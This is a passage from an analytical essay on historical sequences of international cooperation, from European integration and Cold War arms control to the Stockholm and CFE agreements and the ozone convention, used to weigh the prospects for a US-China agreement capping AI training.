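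Hooghe and Marks wrote mainly about the period since Maastricht, but the 1954 vote also fits their account. A common army raised questions of identity that coal did not, and French politicians argued about it more bitterly than about almost anything else in those years. Public attention may depend more on the subject than on how far integration has gone. A training cap would probably attract a lot of attention, given how much AI companies spend and how many people they employ. This attention could help the cap if voters fear AI more than they distrust the rival government.

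### Defence cooperation in 2026

In 2026, 72 years after the French vote, the EU still has no common army. Each government commands its own forces, and the treaties require a unanimous decision to move to a common defence. Most members rely on NATO for war planning.

EU members have expanded their defence cooperation without closing this gap. Since 2009 the EU treaties have obliged them to help one another against armed attack, and in 2017 most of them began joint equipment and training projects. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU for the first time paid for weapons for another country's war. In May 2025 it set up a fund that can lend members up to €150 billion to buy arms, mostly through joint purchases.

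Economic integration made that fund easier to create. The Commission already knew how to borrow on behalf of the members, and the governments used a treaty clause for economic emergencies that does not require unanimity. The capacity built through economic integration thus spilled over into defence further than Hoffmann's argument would suggest. But the governments acted when they did much more because of Russia and doubts about American protection than because of anything the EU had done before.

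Finland and Sweden are a small test of how far EU members trust the union to defend them. Both had belonged to the EU since 1995 and were covered by its promise of help if attacked, but when they felt threatened in 2022, they applied to join NATO. After 27 years of shared markets, laws and courts, they still wanted a stronger guarantee than their EU partners could give them.

Among the hard issues, European integration reached money after about four decades and arms purchasing after about seven, but it has not reached command of the armed forces. A cap on AI training probably most resembles military command, because a state that was cheated could suffer lasting harm.

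### What Washington and Beijing lack

The European states also had a common protector, which the United States and China lack. France could risk cooperating with West Germany because a stronger state protected both, but the United States and China are each the main danger the other prepares for. Shared fear of AI could give them a motive to cooperate, but it wouldn't protect either from being cheated.

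The United States and China also have no shared court with real authority over them. In the EU, a company can challenge its own government for breaking a common rule, so enforcement doesn't depend on another government's willingness to retaliate. The nearest equivalent for the United States and China is the World Trade Organization, whose appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. An AI agreement between the two countries would have to rely on inspection and the threat of withdrawal.

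Organised business demand for common rules is weaker too. American chipmakers want to sell to Chinese customers, but they are asking for fewer restrictions, not a joint authority. Some American AI developers want tighter limits on those sales. European manufacturers, by contrast, wanted common rules because different national rules kept them out of each other's markets. A shared test standard might create some of this demand if companies could pass one test and sell in both countries, though neither government is likely to allow the other country's most capable models into sensitive work.

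Hoffmann thought that joint institutions suit small states best, because small states gain most from rules that restrain their larger neighbours, and that large states tire of such institutions. The United States and China would be much larger relative to any institution they created than France was relative to the EEC.

These difficulties would not have surprised Haas. According to Ruggie and colleagues, he expected cooperation where governments care more about welfare than national power, where organised groups can press for it, and where the task can be separated from security. He accepted that other political systems might have something that serves the same function as European pluralism. But he warned in 1961 that integration elsewhere would follow its own impulses rather than a universal law drawn from Europe.

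Haas also tested the idea outside Europe. The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, brings together governments, employers and unions to write labour standards. Haas coded more than 40 years of its conventions and found few of the consequences his theory predicted. A worldwide AI standards body would look more like the ILO than like the Coal and Steel Community, unless its members gave it binding power over something they would rather keep under their own control.

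## Cold War nuclear agreements: from the hotline to limits on missiles

Unlike the states of Western Europe, the United States and the Soviet Union had no common protector, so their nuclear agreements are a closer precedent for Washington and Beijing. They also appear to have started with the easier issues. The two countries set up a crisis line and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, and first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972. But this order alone doesn't show that the earlier agreements led to the later ones, and in some cases the dates are evidence that they didn't.

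### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had to decide how to respond to contradictory letters from Moscow. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) notes that a proposal for a direct link had failed in 1958. The United States proposed one again two months after the crisis, and Moscow accepted in April 1963. On 20 June the two governments signed an agreement to set up the link, using teleprinters rather than telephones. It was their first bilateral arms control agreement.

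Fear of war clearly helped produce the hotline, but there is little sign that the hotline helped bring about the test ban. The line began working on 30 August 1963, more than three weeks after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the test ban, so no message sent over it can have contributed. Signing the hotline agreement in June may have improved the mood, but Khrushchev had already agreed by then to hold test-ban talks in Moscow.

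The hotline's later record is mixed. In the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. President Johnson used some to reassure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he too wanted to restrain Israel. Kosygin complained that Israel's actions didn't match Johnson's words, then threatened military action. Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, used the line during the India-Pakistan war "to keep up the pressure". Miller concludes that the hotline can inflame a crisis as well as calm one, depending on what leaders send. An AI incident channel would have the same weakness.

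### Experts first, then five years of deadlock

The test ban had begun with technical cooperation. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

The National Security Archive (2003), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, credits this report with helping the United States decide to stop testing. President Eisenhower offered a one-year halt the day after the experts finished, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961. This is the strongest evidence in the sequence that technical work can lead to restraint, and it took only a few months.

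The technical agreement did not last, however. New American data suggested that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When the United States presented the data in January 1959, the Soviet delegation refused to reopen the question. John Foster Dulles, then secretary of state, had expected Moscow to see the change as a "breach of faith". The Soviet delegation was right to doubt the numbers. US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but their work was so secret that the error went undiscovered for years. The scientists had agreed on detection methods when no treaty depended on them. Once a treaty did, each government had a reason to dispute the science, as we would expect from Fearon's argument about shared definitions.

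By spring 1960 the negotiators were close to a ban that would have exempted small underground tests. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the planned summit failed to produce a deal. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin.

The main dispute was over how many suspicious events inspectors could investigate on site each year. The United States started at 20, later treated 8 to 10 as enough, and by early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a December 1962 letter, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, but he would accept only two or three. *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, reports that he regarded any more as close to spying. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered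 that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position".

On 2 July 1963, according to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, because it would avoid the inspection problem. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The negotiations then took only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

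### What the 1963 treaty stopped

The table uses the yearly figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. It leaves out the two bombs dropped on Japan and the joint British-American tests. The atmospheric tests include a few that took place under water.

| | To the end of 1962 | 1963 | 1964 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US, atmospheric** | 211 | 4 | 0 |
| **US, underground** | 89 | 43 | 683 |
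| **Soviet, atmospheric** | 219 | 0 | 0 |
| **Soviet, underground** | 2 | 0 | 494 |

The treaty had some depth, especially for the Soviet Union, which had carried out all but two of its tests above ground or under water. The United States had already begun to move its tests underground, conducting 57 there and 39 in the atmosphere in 1962. Ending superpower tests in the atmosphere also benefited public health. A 2001 US government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

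The treaty did very little to limit weapons development. The United States averaged about 17 tests a year up to 1962 and about 24 a year from 1964 until its last test in 1992. The Soviet average rose from about 16 to 18. These averages can't show what either country would have done without the treaty, but they do show that testing remained frequent after it moved underground.

### Did the partial ban displace a full one?

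The records from 1963 give little reason to think that a full ban was within reach. The two governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow or how they would work. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff believed the country could stay ahead only through energetic testing "in all environments", and the National Security Archive judges that their opposition would have doomed a full ban in the Senate. Even the partial ban, which the Chiefs accepted, would have failed if 15 of the 80 senators who voted for it had switched sides.

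Holding out for a full test ban had not worked either. The United States proposed partial bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The Soviet Union rejected the 1959 offer, insisting on a full ban, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial one until the late spring of 1963. During those four years, no partial agreement reduced the pressure for a full ban, yet the negotiators still did not agree on one.

The case for crowding out is much stronger for the years after 1963. Campaigners had won broad support because people feared fallout, and the treaty removed most of the fallout but not the arms race. According to the National Security Archive (2013), no one seriously tried to revive the full ban until Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. The treaty may also have made its opponents stronger. To win the Joint Chiefs' support for the partial ban, Kennedy accepted conditions that included a vigorous programme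 of underground testing, which a full ban would have stopped.

Both governments also helped keep the public quiet. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, which arguably broke the treaty, but American and Soviet diplomats complained to each other only in private. In December 1971 a State Department official, Holsey Handyside, told a British diplomat that this "gentlemen's agreement" benefited both countries. He raised the leaks with Moscow partly to limit opposition to "all nuclear testing". This is unusually direct evidence that officials wanted to prevent pressure for a harder agreement from returning, although it doesn't show that speaking openly would have led to a full ban.

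Pressure for a full test ban was lacking, and the Pentagon opposed one throughout the Nixon years. Moscow kept asking for a full ban, and President Nixon responded in 1974 with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. President Carter's attempt at a full ban failed because of the Pentagon's doubts and worsening relations with Moscow.

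The preamble to the 1963 treaty promised further talks on ending all tests, which campaigners could cite when pressing for a full ban. In January 1991 the treaty's non-nuclear members called a conference to amend it into one. The partial treaty thus gave campaigners a forum, but it also let any of the three original parties veto an amendment, and the United States and Britain opposed this one.

Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Russia and the United States had stopped testing. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, 33 years after the partial ban, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, last reviewed in October 2025, the treaty still cannot enter into force because nine key states have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in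 2023. Yet the last nuclear test in the tally is North Korea's in September 2017, so the treaty has probably helped create a norm that most governments respect even without being legally bound.

### Osgood's plan and Kennedy's moves in 1963

The American psychologist Charles Osgood thought rivals could reduce tension before they were ready to negotiate. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed a strategy called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. One state announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond with a step of its own choosing. It keeps its nuclear deterrent throughout, so each step carries little risk. It continues for a time even if it gets no response, but later steps depend increasingly on what the other side does. Heinrich's *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism*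 contrasts Osgood's plan with a similar one by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. Osgood wanted steps that changed military forces enough to make the other side feel less threatened, while Etzioni thought they should be mainly symbolic.

Etzioni later argued that Kennedy had in effect carried out this experiment. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy called for easing tensions and promised to halt atmospheric tests as long as other countries did the same. Soviet newspapers reprinted the speech, and Khrushchev praised it and announced a halt to strategic bomber production. The hotline and test ban followed that summer, and in October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

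This was a poor test of Osgood's plan, though. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already been exchanging secret messages, and the speech itself announced the Moscow talks. Kennedy also gave up little by making his promise. The United States had finished its main series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and the Soviet Union carried out no tests of any kind in 1963. By the logic of the learning models, his promise therefore revealed little.

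The psychologist Daniel Druckman doubted that unilateral steps could work between states that deeply distrust each other. In Heinrich's account, he argued that small steps get no response and large ones leave the state that takes them vulnerable, so reciprocal steps are more a result of improving relations than a cause. The shock of the Cuban missile crisis could have produced both Kennedy's speech and Khrushchev's reply.

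The Soviet Union's March 1958 decision to stop nuclear testing is arguably a better test case. It came before any agreement to negotiate and put Washington under strong political pressure. Within eight months all three nuclear powers had stopped, though all three carried out last-minute tests that autumn. The moratorium held for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors, but nothing prevented Khrushchev from ending it when he wanted to.

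### From the test ban to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy wanted a test ban partly to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said he could imagine 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. The Soviet government was particularly worried about West Germany acquiring them. In August 1962 US Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that both countries would be better off if no others developed these weapons. The shared interest behind the NPT therefore existed before the test ban, and it helps explain both treaties.

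China refused to sign the test ban and exploded its first bomb in October 1964, which made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons more urgent. The main obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty was an American plan for a joint nuclear fleet with European allies, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The Johnson administration let the plan lapse, a concession that did more to advance the talks than anything in the test ban. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the treaty's central articles in late 1966.

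The NPT also required little of the superpowers. International inspectors would check non-nuclear states, while the United States and the Soviet Union kept their arsenals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting further proliferation. An AI agreement that stopped other countries from catching up might appeal to Washington and Beijing for the same reason, without bringing them closer to limiting each other.

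The link from the NPT to missile limits is more direct. Non-nuclear states secured Article VI, a promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race, in return for giving up the bomb. On 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature, Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on strategic missiles. But he had pressed Kosygin to limit missile defences a year earlier, so Article VI added pressure to an existing effort. Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August, and the talks didn't open until November 1969.

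### The agreements of 1972

On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, later known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

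In the talks, Moscow wanted to settle the easier subject, missile defences, first and leave offensive missiles for later. The United States refused because it expected to have less leverage over offensive missiles once Moscow had the limits on defences it wanted. The deadlock lasted until May 1971, when the two governments agreed to negotiate both together. This was issue linkage of the kind described earlier, and it probably produced a limit on offensive missiles sooner than an ABM treaty alone would have.

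Even some of the easier measures came out of these hard negotiations. In September 1971, while SALT was still under way, the two governments agreed to add satellite links to the hotline and to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents and missile launches.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement has a similar history. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at dangerously close range, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement, signed by the US navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy on 25 May 1972, bans simulated attacks on the other side's ships, sets rules for manoeuvring near them and provides for annual meetings between the two navies. It came one day before the missile agreements, too late to have built trust for them. It worked well as a safety measure for decades, but it never led to limits on the size of the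 fleets, which the US Navy strongly opposed.

Like the test ban, the 1972 freeze left both countries free to shift their activity to areas it did not cover. It limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each. Their stocks of strategic warheads grew substantially over the following decade.

### Fear, parity and satellites

Fear after the Cuban missile crisis explains the hotline and the renewed interest in a test ban, but it wasn't strong enough to produce agreement on inspections. It explains SALT less well, because by 1972 the crisis was nearly ten years old.

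Parity between the two arsenals explains more. In 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States, and Khrushchev's remark about inspectors shows that he wanted to hide this weakness. By 1972 it had more long-range missile launchers than the United States, though fewer warheads and bombers. Neither side could expect to keep a decisive lead, and the Soviet Union could accept a freeze without accepting clear inferiority.

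Satellites solved much of the verification problem. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960, and both 1972 agreements relied on "national technical means", which mainly meant satellites and which each side promised not to interfere with. Without satellites, an agreement would have needed the kind of inspections that had defeated the full test ban. Satellites could count silos much more easily than the warheads inside a missile, which helps explain why the limits applied to launchers. But satellites didn't guarantee a deal, since the first limits came twelve years after the first photographs.

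Earlier agreements still helped in smaller ways. They gave officials experience of dealing with each other, and the test ban showed that a treaty could work without inspectors on either side's territory. But the ability to verify compliance, which mattered most, came from rival intelligence programmes rather than from cooperation. Neither superpower accepted on-site inspection of its own missiles until the INF Treaty of 1987.

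The strategist Colin Gray had a broader objection to arms control. In Heinrich's paraphrase, his paradox is that arms control is unrealistic when states need it most and unnecessary when it is realistic. Hostile states don't trust each other enough to accept limits, and friendly states have little reason to want them. If Gray was right, early agreements are mainly a sign that relations have already improved, and further agreements will stop when relations worsen. The U-2 crisis and the invasion of Czechoslovakia both fit this pattern.

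But Gray's paradox goes too far. In 1963 and 1972 the superpowers still had weapons aimed at each other and good reason to limit them. The Cuban missile crisis also showed that a dangerous confrontation can make some agreements easier, because rivals who don't trust each other can still fear the same accident. Gray's argument applies better to deep limits, which leave a state vulnerable if its rival cheats, than to hotlines and rules for ships.

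### What remains in force in late 2026

| Agreement | Status |
|---|---|
| **Hotline (1963), with later upgrades** | In force |
| **Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)** | In force |
| **NPT (1968)** | In force, with no end date since 1995 |
| **Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972)** | In force, renewed automatically every three years |
| **ABM Treaty (1972)** | Ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew |
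| **SALT I interim agreement (1972)** | Expired in 1977 |
| **Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974)** | In force since 1990 |
| **CTBT (1996)** | Not in force |

An agreement can be in force but little used. DW's *Ukraine war* (2023) reported in August 2023 that little was known about how Washington and Moscow were communicating.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The crisis line and the naval safety rules have therefore outlasted every numerical limit on those weapons. Both governments have kept them through long periods of hostility because they reduce the risk of an accident and require them to give up little. But more than half a century of keeping them didn't build enough trust or shared interest to preserve the harder limits.

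## Confidence-building in Europe: from notified manoeuvres to cuts in armies, 1975–1990

In Europe, governments moved from confidence-building measures to binding cuts in weapons, and some had planned that order. In 1978 France proposed a conference in two phases, the first on confidence-building measures and the second on reducing conventional (non-nuclear) forces from the Atlantic to the Urals. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* traces the plan through British, French and American archives. The first phase produced an agreement in 1986, and a treaty on conventional forces followed in 1990. It is still disputed whether the first agreement made the second possible or whether both had to wait for a Soviet leader who wanted them.

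### From Helsinki to Stockholm

In August 1975 the 35 members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, including both superpowers and nearly every European state, signed the Helsinki Final Act. Among other things, they promised to tell each other about large military manoeuvres on "a voluntary basis". In Stockholm in 1986, the same 35 states adopted much stricter rules, which they described as politically binding.

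| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| **Manoeuvres to announce** | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| **Notice** | 21 days | 42 days |
| **Soviet territory covered** | 250 km from its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| **Foreign observers** | If the host chose to invite them | Compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| **Very large exercises** | No extra rule | Over 40,000 troops, announced the year before; over 75,000, a year earlier still |
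| **Inspection** | None | Up to three a year in each country |

The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986) let a state that doubted another's compliance request an inspection by naming an area and giving its reasons. The other state had to agree within 24 hours, even if it disputed the reasons. Up to four inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request and spend 48 hours checking the area from the ground or the air, with their own maps and cameras. But the host could keep them out of military installations and other sensitive places.

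This was the first time the Soviet Union had accepted inspection of military activity on its own territory in an agreement with the West. To get the deal, NATO accepted a higher threshold for notice than it wanted. Its military advisers did not expect the difference to matter much, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

### Cutting missiles, then armies

In December 1987 US President Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction and could visit listed sites at short notice, 20 times a year for the first three years and less often for the next ten. Each country also kept a permanent team of inspectors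 outside one of the other's missile factories.

Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that even more intrusive inspections were proposed in 1987, mostly by the Soviet side. By then some of the reluctance was American. Time quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall", and Washington reduced its own demands. American AI companies might react similarly if Beijing unexpectedly agreed to mutual inspection of data centres.

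The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) followed in November 1990. It allowed each alliance the same number of weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals:

- 20,000 tanks
- 30,000 armoured combat vehicles
- 20,000 artillery pieces
- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, most of them from the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. But before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

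The Helsinki states adopted the Vienna Document two days before the CFE signing, adding a yearly exchange of data on forces and weapons to the Stockholm rules. NATO had failed to get such an exchange in 1986. Robert Barry, the chief American negotiator at Stockholm, testified that Soviet officials would not even agree to name the divisions taking part in an exercise, which Western governments had done routinely since 1975 (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986).

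### What one agreement passed to the next

The CFE Treaty took several things from Stockholm, including the area it covered. Soviet negotiators first agreed to cover everything up to the Urals in 1983, when the subject was only confidence-building. The later talks on cutting forces started from the same area.

The CFE Treaty's inspection rules also drew on those agreed at Stockholm. There, NATO had wanted to limit how many inspections each country could request, while the Warsaw Pact wanted to limit how many each had to accept. The Warsaw Pact's method favoured its own side, which had seven members to NATO's sixteen. Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to use that method, and set the limit at three inspections per country. The CFE Treaty also based its quotas on how many inspections each state had to accept. Its inspectors gave 36 hours' notice, and its challenge inspections took place in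 a "specified area", a term from the Stockholm rules.

Some of the same people also worked on successive agreements, including Oleg Grinevsky, who negotiated for the Soviet Union at Stockholm and later led its delegation at the CFE talks. The United States set up an inspection agency in 1988 for the INF Treaty and later gave it the CFE inspections as well. This is good evidence that capacity built for one agreement can be used for a later one, although the agency was created to verify missile cuts, which were not an easy issue.

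The link from Stockholm to the INF Treaty is harder to establish. Kosaka argues that Stockholm paved the way for on-site inspection in the INF Treaty and several later ones. Barry had told the commission he hoped for something similar, with the first trials helping to develop a model for the "much more demanding task" of monitoring cuts. But American officers carried out the first Stockholm inspection, of an exercise near Minsk, only in August 1987, four months before the INF signing. They watched troops in a field, while INF inspectors needed access to missile bases and a factory, sites of a kind that a host could close to inspectors under the Stockholm rules. There was little time for Stockholm to provide practical experience for INF, but it could have set a precedent. That may have mattered inside the Soviet government, where the armed forces and the KGB had just lost an argument about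 secrecy.

### Ten thin years and a new leader

There are very few signs from the decade after Helsinki that small measures build trust on their own. A review meeting in Belgrade in 1977–78 added no new measures. In 1981 the Soviet Union gave notice of Zapad-81, an exercise with about 100,000 troops, but left out required details, including the number of troops. The US government judged this a breach. The review meeting after Belgrade, in Madrid, took three years to agree on terms for the Stockholm conference.

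In late 1983, as NATO began deploying new missiles in Western Europe, Soviet delegations walked out of the nuclear talks, and the Warsaw Pact suspended the talks on troop cuts. The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, but delegates spent the first eighteen months arguing about its purpose, according to the U.S. Department of State's introduction to the Stockholm document. The Soviet Union wanted declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, while NATO wanted notice and inspection of military activities.

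Gorbachev took power in March 1985. On 26 June 1986 he invited Grinevsky to a meeting of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, which was unusual, and sided with him in favour of inspection. Sergey Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected but had to announce the concession himself in Stockholm in late August. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits the decision to Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and Grinevsky, who together overcame opposition from the military and the KGB. Hotta concludes that the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 was not the decisive cause.

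Barry's testimony supports the same conclusion. Some NATO governments had thought a permanent consultative body would make inspection easier for Moscow to accept, and Moscow had earlier insisted on one, but it eventually accepted inspection without it. A gradual build-up of joint institutions was unnecessary once the Soviet leadership had changed its mind.

The Soviet Union was also willing to cut forces before it had any experience of inspection. In June 1986 the Warsaw Pact proposed that each alliance remove 100,000 to 150,000 troops within two years. In December 1988, before the CFE talks opened, Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, whatever NATO did. During 1990 the new governments of Czechoslovakia and Hungary arranged for all Soviet troops to leave. Some of the reductions that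 the CFE Treaty required would therefore have happened without it.

So Gorbachev's change of policy explains the timing far better than a slow growth of trust does, but it doesn't explain why his policy first produced an agreement at Stockholm. In January 1986 he had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, but Hotta finds that Soviet diplomacy changed little in practice for some time afterwards. At Stockholm, NATO had submitted its proposals in 1984, the delegations knew each other's positions, and the conference had to end in September, so a decision taken in Moscow in June could become an agreement within three months. The existing talks had made the agreement quicker to reach, which matters a good deal if a willing government may not last long, and Gorbachev was in power for less than seven years.

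The Stockholm talks had also kept a channel open. They were the only East–West arms negotiation to continue through the winter of 1983–84, and when foreign ministers came for the opening, the American and Soviet ministers agreed to resume the talks on troop cuts. Kosaka quotes the deputy director of a Soviet research institute as saying that Moscow would not have agreed to this in a purely bilateral setting. That is a reason to keep some AI talks multilateral, since they can let a government that has walked out on its rival return without appearing to give in.

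European governments wanted an agreement so much that they were willing to accept a weaker one. In June 1986 West Germany drafted a compromise that gave up on-site inspection in return for better conditions for observers. West Germany and Britain then turned this into the package that NATO offered in July. If Moscow had accepted it, the Stockholm agreement would have lacked on-site inspection, the measure that made it useful as a step towards cuts in armies. Supporters of a sequence can be so keen to keep it moving that they give up the part that matters most for the next stage.

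The Helsinki Final Act also contained promises on human rights, which the West had demanded as part of a package and which Moscow disliked. Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that dissidents and Western governments used these promises to weaken communist rule and encourage reform. If he is right, the 1975 agreement helped bring about the political change that made the later agreements possible, but through its human rights promises rather than its notices of manoeuvres.

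### The direct attempt in Vienna

While the Helsinki process went on, NATO and the Warsaw Pact tried to negotiate troop cuts directly. The Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction talks, which NATO had made a condition of its participation in the Helsinki conference, opened in Vienna in October 1973 and covered forces in Central Europe. They ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

The two alliances agreed in principle on equal ceilings of about 900,000 troops each, but not on how many the Warsaw Pact already had. NATO estimated the Pact's ground forces at roughly 150,000 more than the Pact reported in 1976. If NATO was right, the Pact would have to remove many more troops to reach the ceiling. The troop count, like the earthquake data in the test-ban talks, was a technical question that had become as hard to settle as the limits that depended on it. In 1985 NATO offered to postpone the dispute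 and start with small withdrawals checked by up to 30 inspections a year. Soviet negotiators would not accept that much inspection.

This is weaker evidence for the easy-first order than it first appears. The direct attempt failed and the gradual one succeeded, but the gradual track also produced little for most of those years, and the same Soviet secrecy obstructed both. The CFE talks then took on the hard issue directly and finished in about 20 months. What had changed between 1973 and 1989 was mainly what Moscow was willing to accept. The later negotiators also chose a better subject by limiting tanks and guns, which are easier to count than soldiers and harder to bring back once destroyed.

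The Vienna talks are also a warning for critics of easy-first sequencing. In the early 1970s Senator Mike Mansfield pressed for large American troop withdrawals from Europe. The Nixon administration replied that unilateral cuts would throw away its bargaining position just before negotiations began. The talks helped to relieve pressure for reductions, although reductions were their stated purpose. Governments could use talks on an AI training cap in the same way, by telling their legislators to wait for the outcome.

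### After 2007

In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty. It objected to NATO's enlargement and to NATO members' refusal to ratify an updated version of the treaty while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Most NATO members stopped sending Russia their treaty data in 2011. Russia withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members suspended the treaty in response. The INF Treaty had ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

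The Vienna Document outlived both treaties but had less and less effect. Under the Stockholm rules, states did not have to give advance notice of exercises called without warning to the troops, or invite observers if those exercises lasted 72 hours or less. The Vienna Document kept this exemption, and Russia often held such exercises from 2013. In February 2022, with more than 100,000 Russian troops near its border, Ukraine used the document's procedure to demand an explanation. Russia did not give one and invaded less than two weeks later.

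The silence was somewhat informative, because a government with nothing to hide could easily have answered. But Ukraine and its partners already had satellite pictures of the troops. An AI incident channel could be more useful then if it covered events that outsiders cannot photograph.

Western trust seems to have lasted about as long as Gorbachev's government. Western leaders had come to believe that Gorbachev preferred to keep his agreements, but that belief was a poor guide to what Vladimir Putin would do twenty years later. Two decades of inspections and data exchange did not keep Russia in the CFE Treaty once its leaders thought the limits no longer suited them.

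The treaty's physical effects lasted longer. Russia could stop reporting its tanks, but the ones it had cut up under the treaty were gone, and rebuilding the Soviet army of 1988 would have taken many years and a lot of money. A cap on AI training would be much easier to reverse, because a government that withdrew would still have its chips and engineers. It could start a larger training run almost at once unless the agreement had also reduced or dismantled the hardware.

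## Five other planned sequences: ozone, climate, forests, biological weapons and Asian security

The Stockholm rules came eleven years after Helsinki, and the CFE Treaty came fifteen years after it. Both depended on a change of leader in Moscow. Five other processes also began with a framework, a voluntary measure or an exchange of information. Only the ozone talks quickly produced binding limits that the members later tightened.

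| Process | First step | Next step sought | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone** | Convention on research and data, 1985 | Limits on ozone-destroying chemicals | Binding cuts agreed in 1987, tightened from 1990 | 2.5 years |
| **Climate** | Convention with a non-binding aim, 1992 | Binding cuts in emissions | Cuts for industrial countries agreed in 1997; self-chosen targets for all from 2015 | 5.5 years to Kyoto, 23.5 to Paris |
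| **Forests** | Non-binding principles, 1992; UN forum, 2000 | A forest treaty | A voluntary instrument, 2007 | No treaty after 34 years |
| **Biological weapons** | Yearly exchange of information, 1986 | Verification | Talks collapsed in 2001; a new group is discussing it in 2026 | No verification after 40 years |
| **ASEAN Regional Forum** | Confidence-building, 1995 | Preventive diplomacy, then conflict resolution | Little progress beyond the first stage by 2019 | 24 years |

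### Ozone

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Eleven years later governments adopted the Vienna Convention. The text, in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985), commits them to cooperate on research, monitoring and the exchange of data, and to take "appropriate" measures against harmful activities. It set no limit on CFCs. (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme.)

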